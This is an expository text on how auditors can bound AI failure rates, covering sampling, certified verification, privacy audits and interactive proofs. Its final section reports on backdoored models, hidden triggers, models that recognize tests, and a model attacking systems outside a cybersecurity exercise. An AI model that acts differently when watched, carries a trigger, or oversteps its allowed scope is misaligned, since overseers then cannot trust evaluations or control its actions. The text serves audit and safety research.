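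The theorem covers all pairs of κ and ρ at once, up to a maximum confidence, so the auditor can choose a pair after seeing the results. An auditor who fixes one pair in advance can use the exact binomial method and a smaller sample. Blohm and colleagues also allow the auditor to use an attack instead of the local proof. An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest bad input, so the result then describes robustness against that attack only.

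Wadhwa and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. For each task, they drew 300 prompts by combining ordinary requests with system prompts designed to bring out failures. They ran BEAVER on each prompt and calculated a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share of prompts it certified as risky. In a test of leaked email addresses, this share was at least 42 percent for every model, at 95 percent confidence.

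To get an upper bound, the auditor has to treat every undecided prompt as a violation. Suppose BEAVER could prove that 300 random dosage questions each have an elicitation probability of at most 1 percent. The auditor could then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such questions exceed that limit. Even if the assistant always failed on those exceptions, its average failure rate would be at most about 2 percent. If 10 of the 300 were undecided, up to 5.6 percent of such questions might exceed the limit, and the bound on the average would rise to about 6.5 percent.

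Claim B would still be unproved, because a prompt above the limit could be among the exceptions. The average is also far too loose for Claim A, which allows 1 failure in 10,000. To verify Claim A this way, the auditor would need much stricter proofs on at least about 30,000 questions, while ordinary sampling needs about 30,000 conversations and no proofs.

### Proofs from the model's inner workings

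An auditor who understood how a model computes its answers might be able to prove a bound without checking most inputs individually. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input gives its exact accuracy but is the longest possible proof. The researchers used explanations of how the model works to construct shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a verifier program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

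A better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the many small errors that an explanation of the model leaves out, because a worst-case proof has to assume that they all add up rather than cancel out.

Researchers also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers as a combination of a few features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. If a layer can multiply an error by at most K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus the new error that the description adds. With K = 2, ten layers can enlarge an early error about 1,000 times. The errors in current crosscoders are so large that the bound for a full model is useless, although bounds within one type of layer are informative. The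 main tests used a story-writing model with 33 million weights.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) pursue a more modest goal, proving that an observation about a model's attention, such as which tokens it weights most heavily, still holds under every small change to one input. This could help an auditor check an explanation, but it does not bound how often the model fails.

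### Re-running a proof

| Evidence | What the auditor re-runs |
|---|---|
| An input that breaks the limit | The model on that input |
| A bound-propagation proof | The verifier on the same weights and specification, and preferably a second, unrelated verifier |
| Randomized smoothing | The vote, on fresh noisy copies |
| A VALID limit | The guide on the reply, and a test that the product really applies the check |
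| BEAVER's bounds | The model and the judge on each reply that the program found |

The list of safe replies is a good certificate for BEAVER's upper bound. The auditor runs the model once on each reply to recompute its probability, checks with the judge that the reply is safe, and subtracts the total probability from 1. The auditor doesn't need to repeat the search or trust the program that did it.

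Bound-propagation tools rarely output a proof that a simpler program could check. The competition does not yet require one, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without such a proof, the auditor has to trust the tool. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Before relying on a tool, the auditor can test it on problems with known answers, such as the competition's 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without one.

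### When the theorem is right and the system still fails

Rounding can break a correct proof. Many tools calculate as if numbers had unlimited precision, while a deployed model rounds after every step. Take the function

f(x) = x − ((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216)

In exact arithmetic the output is always 0, so a proof that it never exceeds 0.5 is correct. But the common 32-bit number format cannot store 16,777,217, so when x is 1, the computer rounds the inner sum down to 16,777,216 and the output is 1.

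The competition changed its rules because of rounding. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that broke a limit only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a rival's proof only if it broke the original limit with no tolerance, in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other setups. An auditor can ask for a proof that accounts for rounding, which the tool PyRAT offers on ordinary processors, or require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. The proof must also use the same number format as the product.

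A specification can also miss the inputs that matter. One competition benchmark includes a small network that screens medical questions for a chatbot. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verification tool tries to prove that every list inside a box gets the right label. The researchers drew each box around the known rewordings of one sentence. A new wording may fall outside every box, where the proof doesn't cover it. The specification also includes the rule for judging outputs. Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply about explosives as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so their exact bounds are on how often those names appear.

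Finally, the product may run with different settings from those the proof assumes. BEAVER's published bounds apply when the model draws each token at its original probability. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the advice is dangerous. One dangerous token has a probability of 0.9 percent, and 200 safe ones share the rest, at about 0.5 percent each. This prompt is within Claim B's limit, but a product that always picks the most probable token gives the dangerous advice every time. A new system prompt also invalidates the result, because the model then receives a different text from the one in the proof. To show that the theorem applies to the running system, the auditor therefore needs proof of which model, system prompt and rule for choosing tokens it used.

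## Combining upper and lower bounds

A search can give a lower bound on the worst case in Claim B, and a certificate can give an upper bound. Reporting both bounds is called bracketing.

Suppose the auditor re-tests the worst prompt with 4,000 fresh replies instead of 2,000, and 24 of them are dangerous. The measured rate is still 0.6 percent, but the larger sample raises the 99 percent lower limit from 0.27 to 0.35 percent. Suppose the developer also has a certificate that no prompt exceeds 4 percent (an invented figure, since nobody has proved such a limit for a large chat assistant). The true worst-case rate then lies between 0.35 and 4 percent. Claim B's limit of 1 percent falls inside that range, so the verdict is undecided. The same range would confirm a claimed limit of 5 percent and refute one of 0.1 percent.

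Settling Claim B requires either finding a prompt above 1 percent or lowering the certified bound to 1 percent. Searching is usually the better first step, because a single prompt can end the audit. The certificate can also show where to search. If it limits questions about adults to 0.8 percent and questions about children to 4 percent, no question about an adult can refute the claim, so the attacker can use the whole search budget on questions about children. If a team that finds most planted defects still finds nothing above 0.35 percent among those questions, the certificate is probably loose, and the next step is to tighten the proof. The developer is well suited to do this because it has the weights and wants the claim confirmed.

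Both bounds have to describe the same system, settings and judge. An auditor cannot pair a certificate for the filtered product with a failure found when the filter was off. If the bounds match on all three and the lower one exceeds the upper one, at least one of them is wrong.

### Why the developer can compute the upper bound

Weak duality, a short argument from optimization theory, provides upper bounds that an auditor can check without trusting the developer.

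Let W be the highest value of f(x) among inputs that satisfy a constraint g(x) = 0. Now drop the constraint and add a penalty or bonus λ × g(x) instead, where λ is any number. Let D(λ) be the highest value of f(x) + λg(x) over all x, including those that break the constraint. An x that satisfies the constraint has g(x) = 0, so

f(x) = f(x) + λg(x) ≤ D(λ)

This is true of the worst permitted input as well, so W is at most D(λ). Any permitted input also gives a lower bound on W, so for every permitted x and every λ,

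f(x) ≤ W ≤ D(λ)

Any choice of λ gives a valid upper bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one. In the tiny network from the previous section, the two units receive x and −x, and the true maximum is 1. We can treat their inputs as separate numbers a and b between −1 and 1, with the constraint a + b = 0. Setting λ to 0 ignores the constraint and gives a bound of 2. With λ = −1/2, each unit contributes at most 1/2, so the bound is exactly 1. With λ = −1, the bound is 2 again.

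*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) applies this to neural networks. The constraints are the equations that link each layer to the next, and each equation gets its own λ. Without the equations, the problem splits into many small ones that a program can solve separately. The program then adjusts the λs to lower the bound, which is valid whenever the program stops.

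The auditor only has to calculate D(λ) once, so it doesn't matter whether the developer found its λs through months of computation, a guess or a buggy program. But Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so even the best λs can leave a gap between the upper bound and the true worst case.

A failure found by hand and a limit proved by any method can form a bracket, so bracketing does not depend on duality. Sometimes one calculation supplies both sides. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies attackers who add false examples to a classifier's training data. The paper's program repeatedly finds the most damaging example for the current classifier, then adjusts the classifier to cope with it. Each version of the classifier gives an upper bound on the damage, and the collected examples form an actual attack,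 which gives a lower bound.

On two image datasets, with false examples equal to 30 percent of the clean data, none of the attacks tested pushed the error rate above 4 percent. The certified upper bounds were 7 and 10 percent. These bounds were approximate, because they assumed that errors on training and test data were similar and that removing outliers did little harm to the clean data. They also applied to an idealized defence that knew the true centre of each class, which a deployed defence would not know. When the defence had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on the first dataset to 40 percent, compared with the certified bound of 7 percent for the idealized defence.

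### Privacy claims that an attack can refute

Bracketing works well in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a computation, such as a trained model. A training method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of outcomes E,

P(outcome in E with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in E with the other) + δ

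A small ε means an observer can hardly tell whether the record was in the dataset, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The claim is worst-case because it covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every set of outcomes.

The upper bound on ε comes from a proof. In DP-SGD, the standard method, the developer limits how much each example can change the model at each training step and adds a known amount of random noise. The lower bound comes from an attack that guesses whether a model's training data included a particular record. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the record that the attack flags, and FPR the share of models trained without it that the attack wrongly flags. Taking "the attack flags the model" as the set E gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore

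ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. The auditor chooses a dataset and one extra record, called a canary.
2. For each run, a coin toss decides whether the training data include the canary.
3. The attack gives each resulting model a score for how likely it is to have seen the canary, and a threshold turns the scores into guesses.
4. The auditor counts right and wrong guesses, allows for chance with a method such as Clopper-Pearson, and converts the result into a lower bound on ε.

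If an audit's lower bound is above the claimed ε, that is evidence of a violation. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) gives this rule and a matching one for δ. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), there is always a pair of datasets for which the lower bound approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used such an audit to refute a published claim about Backpropagation Clipping, a training method that came with a proof and open-source code. The method classified handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 1 in 100,000, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

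Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled an image of a digit and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the original data and another 100,000 with this image added. They flagged every model whose error score on the image was below 2.64, which included 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. With 174 false alarms, an ε of 0.21 would allow only about 216 correct flags.

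After a very strict allowance for chance, the true-positive rate was at least 4,491 in 100,000 and the false-positive rate at most 274 in 100,000. The formula gives a lower bound on ε of 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed upper bound. The chance of a mistake was below 1 in 10 billion. A smaller audit, with 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim at 99 percent confidence.

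The researchers discarded the models they had used to choose the image and the threshold, for the same reason that the auditor re-tests a prompt on fresh replies. They traced the problem to the code, which divided by the batch size (the number of examples processed together, here 4,096) one time too many and so added 4,096 times too little noise. The method's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the claim covers every possible image, so it would have remained unconfirmed even if this image had revealed nothing.

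A weak attack can miss a violation of the claimed bound. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested several auditing methods on training code with planted faults and a claimed ε of 1.27. Every method caught code that limited each batch's influence instead of each example's. But when the only fault was reduced noise, one method still missed the violation at a true ε of 2.17.

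### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Training thousands of models is infeasible for a large system, and an auditor who fixes the sample size in advance may choose one that is too large or too small. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the auditor check the result after every observation and stop at any point.

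The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the privacy claim. Each observation is a pair of outputs, X from a run with the canary and Y from a run without it. A function s, learned from earlier pairs, tries to score the two kinds of output differently. If b is the size of the bet and τ the largest average difference in scores that the claim allows, then

new stake = old stake × [1 + b × (s(X) − s(Y) − τ)]

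If the claim is true, no bet is profitable on average, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. A stake with this property is an e-process. The auditor rejects the claim when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of rejecting a true claim, so the threshold is 20 when α is 5 percent. If the claim were true and the stake still reached 20 more than 5 percent of the time, a bettor who stopped there would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible without profitable bets. The auditor can therefore stop early and keep the chance of rejecting a true claim within α, whereas an auditor who kept checking an ordinary significance test would eventually reject almost any true claim.

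González and colleagues tried the test on programs that publish an average with added noise, at a claimed ε of 0.01. It caught three of four faulty programs in all 20 trials, after an average of 192 to 331 observations. It caught the fourth in 85 percent of trials, after about 1,140. It never rejected either of the two correct programs. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the faulty programs even with 500,000 observations. The new test needs fewer observations partly because it uses a more accurate formula for τ and partly because it can stop early.

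With access to the intermediate steps of DP-SGD training, the test rejected a claimed ε of 0.01 for a faulty version after an average of 60 observations, well within one training run. Its lower bound on ε rose to 0.43 after 250 observations and 0.59 after 2,500. The bound rises much more slowly when the true ε is larger, and it barely rose when the true ε was about 3. The test also takes the pair of datasets as given, so the auditor has to find a pair that leaks. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the approach to a more detailed definition of privacy and places 10,000 canaries in a single training run.

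In a privacy audit, the developer can use the noise to prove an upper bound on leakage, so the auditor has a definite number to compare with the result of an attack. An auditor of Claim B has no comparable bound on how often a chat assistant can give dangerous advice.

### A bet for each side

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use the same kind of betting to test a group claim. They set up two hypotheses:

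- The model's hypothesis is that no sizeable group of inputs has a failure rate above the limit. In their experiments, a group is sizeable if it makes up at least 5 percent of inputs.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search will have settled on failing groups by the time it has used a budget of m observations.

At each step, the auditor picks a group based on all earlier results, draws a random input from it and has the reply judged. The auditor then updates a stake bet against the hypothesis that the model's failure rate is within the limit. In the simplest version, the stake is multiplied by the probability of the result at some higher failure rate, divided by its probability at the limit.

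Suppose the model has to be right at least 90 percent of the time in every group, and the auditor bets that it is right only 70 percent of the time in the chosen group. A failure has a probability of 30 percent under the bet and 10 percent at the limit, so each failure triples the stake. Each correct reply multiplies it by 70/90, or about 0.78. If the model is right exactly 90 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 70/90 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three failures in a row raise the stake from 1 to 27, which is above the threshold of 20 for the 5 percent level, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the model meets the requirement after three observations.

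If the chosen groups fail 30 percent of the time, the stake takes about 20 observations on average to reach 20. But the stake tends to shrink when the true failure rate is below about 19 percent, so this bet would usually miss a group that fails 15 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test versions of the bet that estimate the failure rate from earlier results. Another refinement spreads the stake over many possible starting points, because a search may take some time to find a bad group.

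In the test of the auditor's hypothesis, by contrast, correct replies raise the stake. If the auditor bets on a failure rate of 2 percent against the limit of 10 percent, each correct reply multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, and the stake exceeds 20 after 36 in a row. The betting can start only at observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because a search that has found nothing might still find a failing group with its next choice. With a budget of m = 40, the earliest possible pass in this example comes after 75 observations.

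The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can run both tests at the 5 percent level without adjusting for multiple tests. But they can both be false when a model has a failing group that the search does not find. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means only that the model passed this particular audit. Strictly, it shows only that at least one group chosen from observation m onwards met the limit.

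The paper's "dual" tests check two statements, one about the model and one about the search. They produce no upper or lower bound on the worst group's failure rate, so they don't bracket that rate and aren't an example of weak duality.

In the first experiment, the researchers simulated a model's answers to 448 graduate-level science questions and set the failure limit at 15 percent. In three of four settings, the simulated model did badly on chemistry. They ran 100 audits per setting, each using up to 250 questions. The version with both refinements detected the failing group most often. An auditor who knew the failing group from the start needed only about 15 to 25 questions. Audits that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed models with a failing group. When no group failed, no method exceeded the permitted false alarm rate.

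The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers in 88 percent of 2,268 comparisons, but in only 58 percent for the category with the lowest agreement. The search had no information about which category each case belonged to, yet it increasingly focused on categories with low agreement. The version with both refinements again did best among the adaptive tests.

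### Would the search eventually find the group?

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit can mean that no sizeable group fails, but only if the search is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that it eventually settles on failing groups whenever one exists. Under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit.

The paper notes that many strategies meet this condition, including random sampling combined with a program that learns to predict failures. But the condition only has to hold "eventually", which may not be within a budget of 40 or 250 observations. A random sample of 40 has a 13 percent chance of containing no inputs from a group that makes up 5 percent of all inputs, and even a few inputs may not be enough to recognize the group. The learning program must also be able to represent the failing group. If failures depend on a detail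 that its summary of the text leaves out, more data will not help.

The definition of a group makes this even harder, because any set of inputs with a large enough share counts. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same question and fails on 1 percent of questions. A group could contain all of those questions and enough others to make up 5 percent of the total. The model would fail on 20 percent of that group, so the hypothesis about the model would be false at a limit of 10 percent. To find such a group, the auditor would have to predict individual errors that may have nothing in common.

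An auditor can plant failing groups in copies of the model, as with planted defects, and measure how often the search finds them within its real budget, rather than rely on the condition.

Random sampling avoids the condition. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.5 percent, a group with a 5 percent share cannot fail more than 10 percent of the time. A random sample of 598 conversations without a failure confirms the 0.5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, and therefore the hypothesis about the model. However, this test rejects some acceptable models, such as one that fails 4 percent of the time in every group.

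### Getting help from an untrusted developer

In an interactive proof, a powerful party called the prover tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier, that a claim is true. The protocol must let an honest prover succeed (completeness) and give a dishonest one only a small probability of getting a false claim accepted (soundness). In an audit, the developer would be the prover.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply this to failure rates. Their simplest protocol has the developer judge a large sample of conversations while the auditor re-checks a few. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 30 percent, and the auditor wants to catch a true rate of 33 percent or more:

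1. The auditor draws 10,000 fresh conversations and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer returns a verdict on each. The auditor continues only if it reports at most 31 percent failures.
3. The auditor picks 300 at random, judges them and rejects the claim if any verdict is wrong.

If the true rate is 33 percent, the sample almost certainly contains more than 32 percent failures. To report 31 percent, the developer has to falsify at least 1 percent of the verdicts, and 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the false verdicts. An auditor working alone would have to judge about 2,600 conversations.

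The saving disappears for rare failures. To hide a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to falsify only 1 verdict in 10,000. The auditor would therefore have to re-check about 30,000 conversations, as many as it would need to confirm Claim A without help.

Honest disagreement between judges is another obstacle. Couteau and colleagues have a version that allows for this, but the difference the auditor wants to detect must be more than twice the average disagreement. An auditor who wants to detect a difference of 1 in 10,000 would need its pharmacists and the developer's to disagree on fewer than 1 conversation in 20,000.

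For real conversations, the auditor still has to collect the whole sample. If a public program generates the inputs, a lottery result can determine which ones the developer must judge, and any number of auditors can re-check the same verdicts with little work, but the bound covers only inputs from that program. Both versions of the audit assume that the developer cannot change the model once the audit starts. The paper presents a theoretical framework, not a working audit system.

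A second prover with opposite interests can help the auditor much more. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), two provers, one of them honest, help a verifier choose the better of two models. Both provers report what they claim are the correct answers to the test questions. If they disagree, the verifier checks one disputed answer and believes whichever prover was right. One expensive check, such as a laboratory experiment, can therefore be enough. A rival company could act as the second prover, but the most precise version of the protocol can require exponential work from the provers.

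PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced in 2021, is about training. The prover has to show that a classifier's average error is close to the lowest that any classifier in a fixed class can achieve. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove that verification takes a number of examples at least proportional to √d, where d is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, a standard measure of its complexity. Learning a good classifier takes a number proportional to d, so verification can at best reduce a million examples to a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

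Their protocol comes close to this limit for classifiers that check whether a number falls within any of a set of intervals. The prover sends a summary of how the data are distributed, and the verifier tests it against its own small sample. These classifiers are far simpler than a language model. The protocol also guarantees only average error relative to the best classifier in the class, so it would not support Claim B even if it scaled to language models.

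### Answers that carry their own proof

Self-Proving models come closer to what Claim B needs, because the verifier checks each answer separately. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. The model's success rate is an average over inputs, but soundness covers every input, so any model, however powerful or dishonest, has only a small probability of getting a wrong answer accepted.

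One test of the idea used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the multipliers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. For this problem, the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

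A model with 6.3 million weights learned to give both a correct answer and a valid proof for 60.3 percent of test pairs. Further training with the verifier's verdicts as the reward raised this to 78.3 percent. Training on examples that included intermediate steps of the calculation gave the best result, 96 percent. A product that used this last model and withheld every answer without a valid proof would give no answer for about 4 percent of such pairs, but it would never give a wrong divisor, whatever the user typed.

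The method needs a separately trained model for each task. Amit and colleagues note that their definition includes models that write proofs for checking programs such as Lean, so the idea extends well beyond arithmetic. The method also needs a verifier that can recognize every wrong answer, which is a harder requirement to meet. For the medical assistant, a program could check that a dose equals the child's weight times the amount per kilogram in a drug reference, but no program can prove that the parent gave the right weight or that the child didn't have insulin an hour ago.

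## When the model behaves differently under test

An auditor testing a model usually assumes that it behaves the same way with customers. That assumption can fail by accident. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. A model can also have a trigger, a rare feature of the input that switches it to different behaviour. Somebody may have planted the trigger, or the model may have learned it in training. A model may also detect that it is being tested and act more or less carefully than it would in real use.

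### What a tester can miss

Srivastava describes all of these cases with the same mathematics. The model has an internal switch that the tester cannot see. The switch is on for at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real ones. While it is off, the model replies exactly as a safe model would. L is the difference between the failure rates with the switch on and off. The tester wants to estimate how often the model fails in real use.

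A passive tester draws m test inputs at random. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ or more, none of them turns the switch on, and a safe model would have given the same replies. But the real failure rates of the safe and unsafe models differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the average error on at least one of the two models is at least

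(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the medical assistant gives dangerous dosage advice whenever a message contains a header that one pharmacy chain's software adds, and never otherwise. The header appears in 1 percent of real conversations but in only 1 in a million test inputs. An auditor who sends 30,000 test inputs has a 3 percent chance of meeting it. The guaranteed error is 0.01/4 × 0.97, or about 0.24 percent, which is 24 times Claim A's limit of 1 in 10,000. (The proof loses a factor of two. An auditor who has seen no failures cannot tell whether the real rate is 0 or 1 percent, and even the safest guess, 0.5 percent, is half a point off either way.)

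In this example, the assistant gives dangerous advice in 100,000 conversations a day. Claim A would still pass the exact binomial test with 30,000 clean replies, because the resulting bound is correct for the test inputs, which almost never contain the header. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the header at least once, the auditor would need about 3 million test inputs but only 299 real conversations.

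An adaptive tester may write any input and choose each one in light of earlier replies. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that earlier replies give no hint of where they are. Each new query then has a chance ε of hitting one, and the guaranteed error is

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

This bound depends on ε instead of δ, so it is far weaker. With the same numbers it is about 2.4 in 10 million, or 1/400 of Claim A's limit. Randomly scattered triggers are on average as rare in real traffic as in the test, so real use cannot be much worse than the test suggests. The result therefore does not show that an adaptive auditor would miss a violation of Claim A. It matters more for Claim B, which a single bad prompt refutes. An attacker with 1 million queries has a 63 percent chance of hitting a trigger if 1 possible input in a million is one, and a 1 percent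 chance if 1 in 100 million is.

A third result restores the large gap between test and use, even for adaptive testers. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Srivastava shows that a model could then have its switch on for every real input, while no tester with black-box access and realistic computing power could tell it from a safe model noticeably better than chance. Whoever supplies the real inputs must hold the secret, so the theorem covers sabotage but not accidents like the missing snow. It also fails if the tester has some other way to run the easy direction of the calculation.

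Srivastava's last result is about white-box access. A probe is a program that reads the model's internal activations and reports whether the switch is on. Its quality γ is the share of "on" cases it catches plus the share of "off" cases it clears, minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. According to the theorem, an auditor can estimate the real failure rate to within ε_R, with at most a chance η of a larger error, by collecting

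18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real traffic and as many test samples. At Claim A's scale, with ε_R at 1 in 10,000 and η at 5 percent, even a perfect probe would need about 10 billion of each.

This does not help an auditor much. Anyone with a random sample of real conversations can count the failures directly. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 184 million conversations for the same precision, and the exact binomial test of Claim A needs far fewer. The published sample size is also unproved, because the proof's formula for correcting the probe's errors mistakenly omits how often the probe fires. In the pharmacy example, with a probe that is right 90 percent of the time on both triggers and non-triggers, the formula would put the failure rate on triggers at about 9 percent instead of 100, and the overall failure rate at minus 0.8 percent.

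### Whether real models are like this

These are worst-case constructions, and Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such a switch. The constructions require the model to match a safe one perfectly whenever the switch is off, which is an especially demanding condition. A real model that fails on one pharmacy's header would probably also do somewhat worse on similar headers, and an auditor could investigate that drop.

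The objection is strong against the adaptive and cryptographic results but much weaker against the passive one. The passive result requires only that real users send a kind of input that the test leaves out, as in the snow example, and doesn't depend on a hidden plan or cryptography.

A dishonest developer can build the worst case on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study a backdoor that lets its owner change a classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a trainer can add one to any classifier so that nobody with black-box access and realistic computing power can find an input on which the altered and original models differ. For certain simple networks, they prove that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with all the weights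 and the training data.

The white-box version also limits certification. If an efficient method could certify honestly trained networks of this kind as robust while rejecting backdoored ones, it would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. A sound and efficient method must therefore also fail to certify nearly all the honest networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for one class of deep networks, an inspector with the full weights and unlimited computing power could still hardly tell whether the trainer had planted a backdoor.

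Many attackers can influence a model only by slipping labelled examples into its training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn any trigger planted this way. The training procedure has to learn the trigger from the attacker's examples, and the defender could run the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

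This is reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data, but less reassuring for an audit. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has none. A developer can also plant a backdoor by changing the weights directly, without relying on labels.

Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. One example in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) is a program that adds numbers (in arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three steps has a 15 percent chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55 percent of the time. If the user repeats the process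 many times, with a new u each time, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

The trick works because addition has a regular structure that links the answer to one problem with the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the true answers come close to a linear function, a polynomial or some other simple forms. Their results assume nothing about the model beyond what the user can check. In the medical assistant, this could protect the step that multiplies a child's weight by a dose per kilogram. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for deciding whether a child with high blood sugar needs insulin now.

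### Models that recognize a test

Recognition, where a model can tell a test from real use, is the failure for which there is direct evidence in current models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Across pairs of one test and one real transcript, the models scored the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

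The models were asked directly, so the study measured whether they can recognize a test, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. The results also depend on the models having answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Which model wrote a real transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use.

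Other evidence comes from models that mention being tested in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the three days Apollo had for testing.

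Counting remarks misses any awareness that the model does not write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that about 6.5 percent of turns showed awareness of a test only in the model's internal activations, while 1.1 percent showed it in the text, with or without an internal sign. Readers of the text alone would have missed about six in seven cases. Live in the Future reported on a later Anthropic method that found unspoken awareness in 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of safety tests about destructive code, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

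A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently, and when it does, it may behave better or worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case, and it noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before overstepping their instructions.

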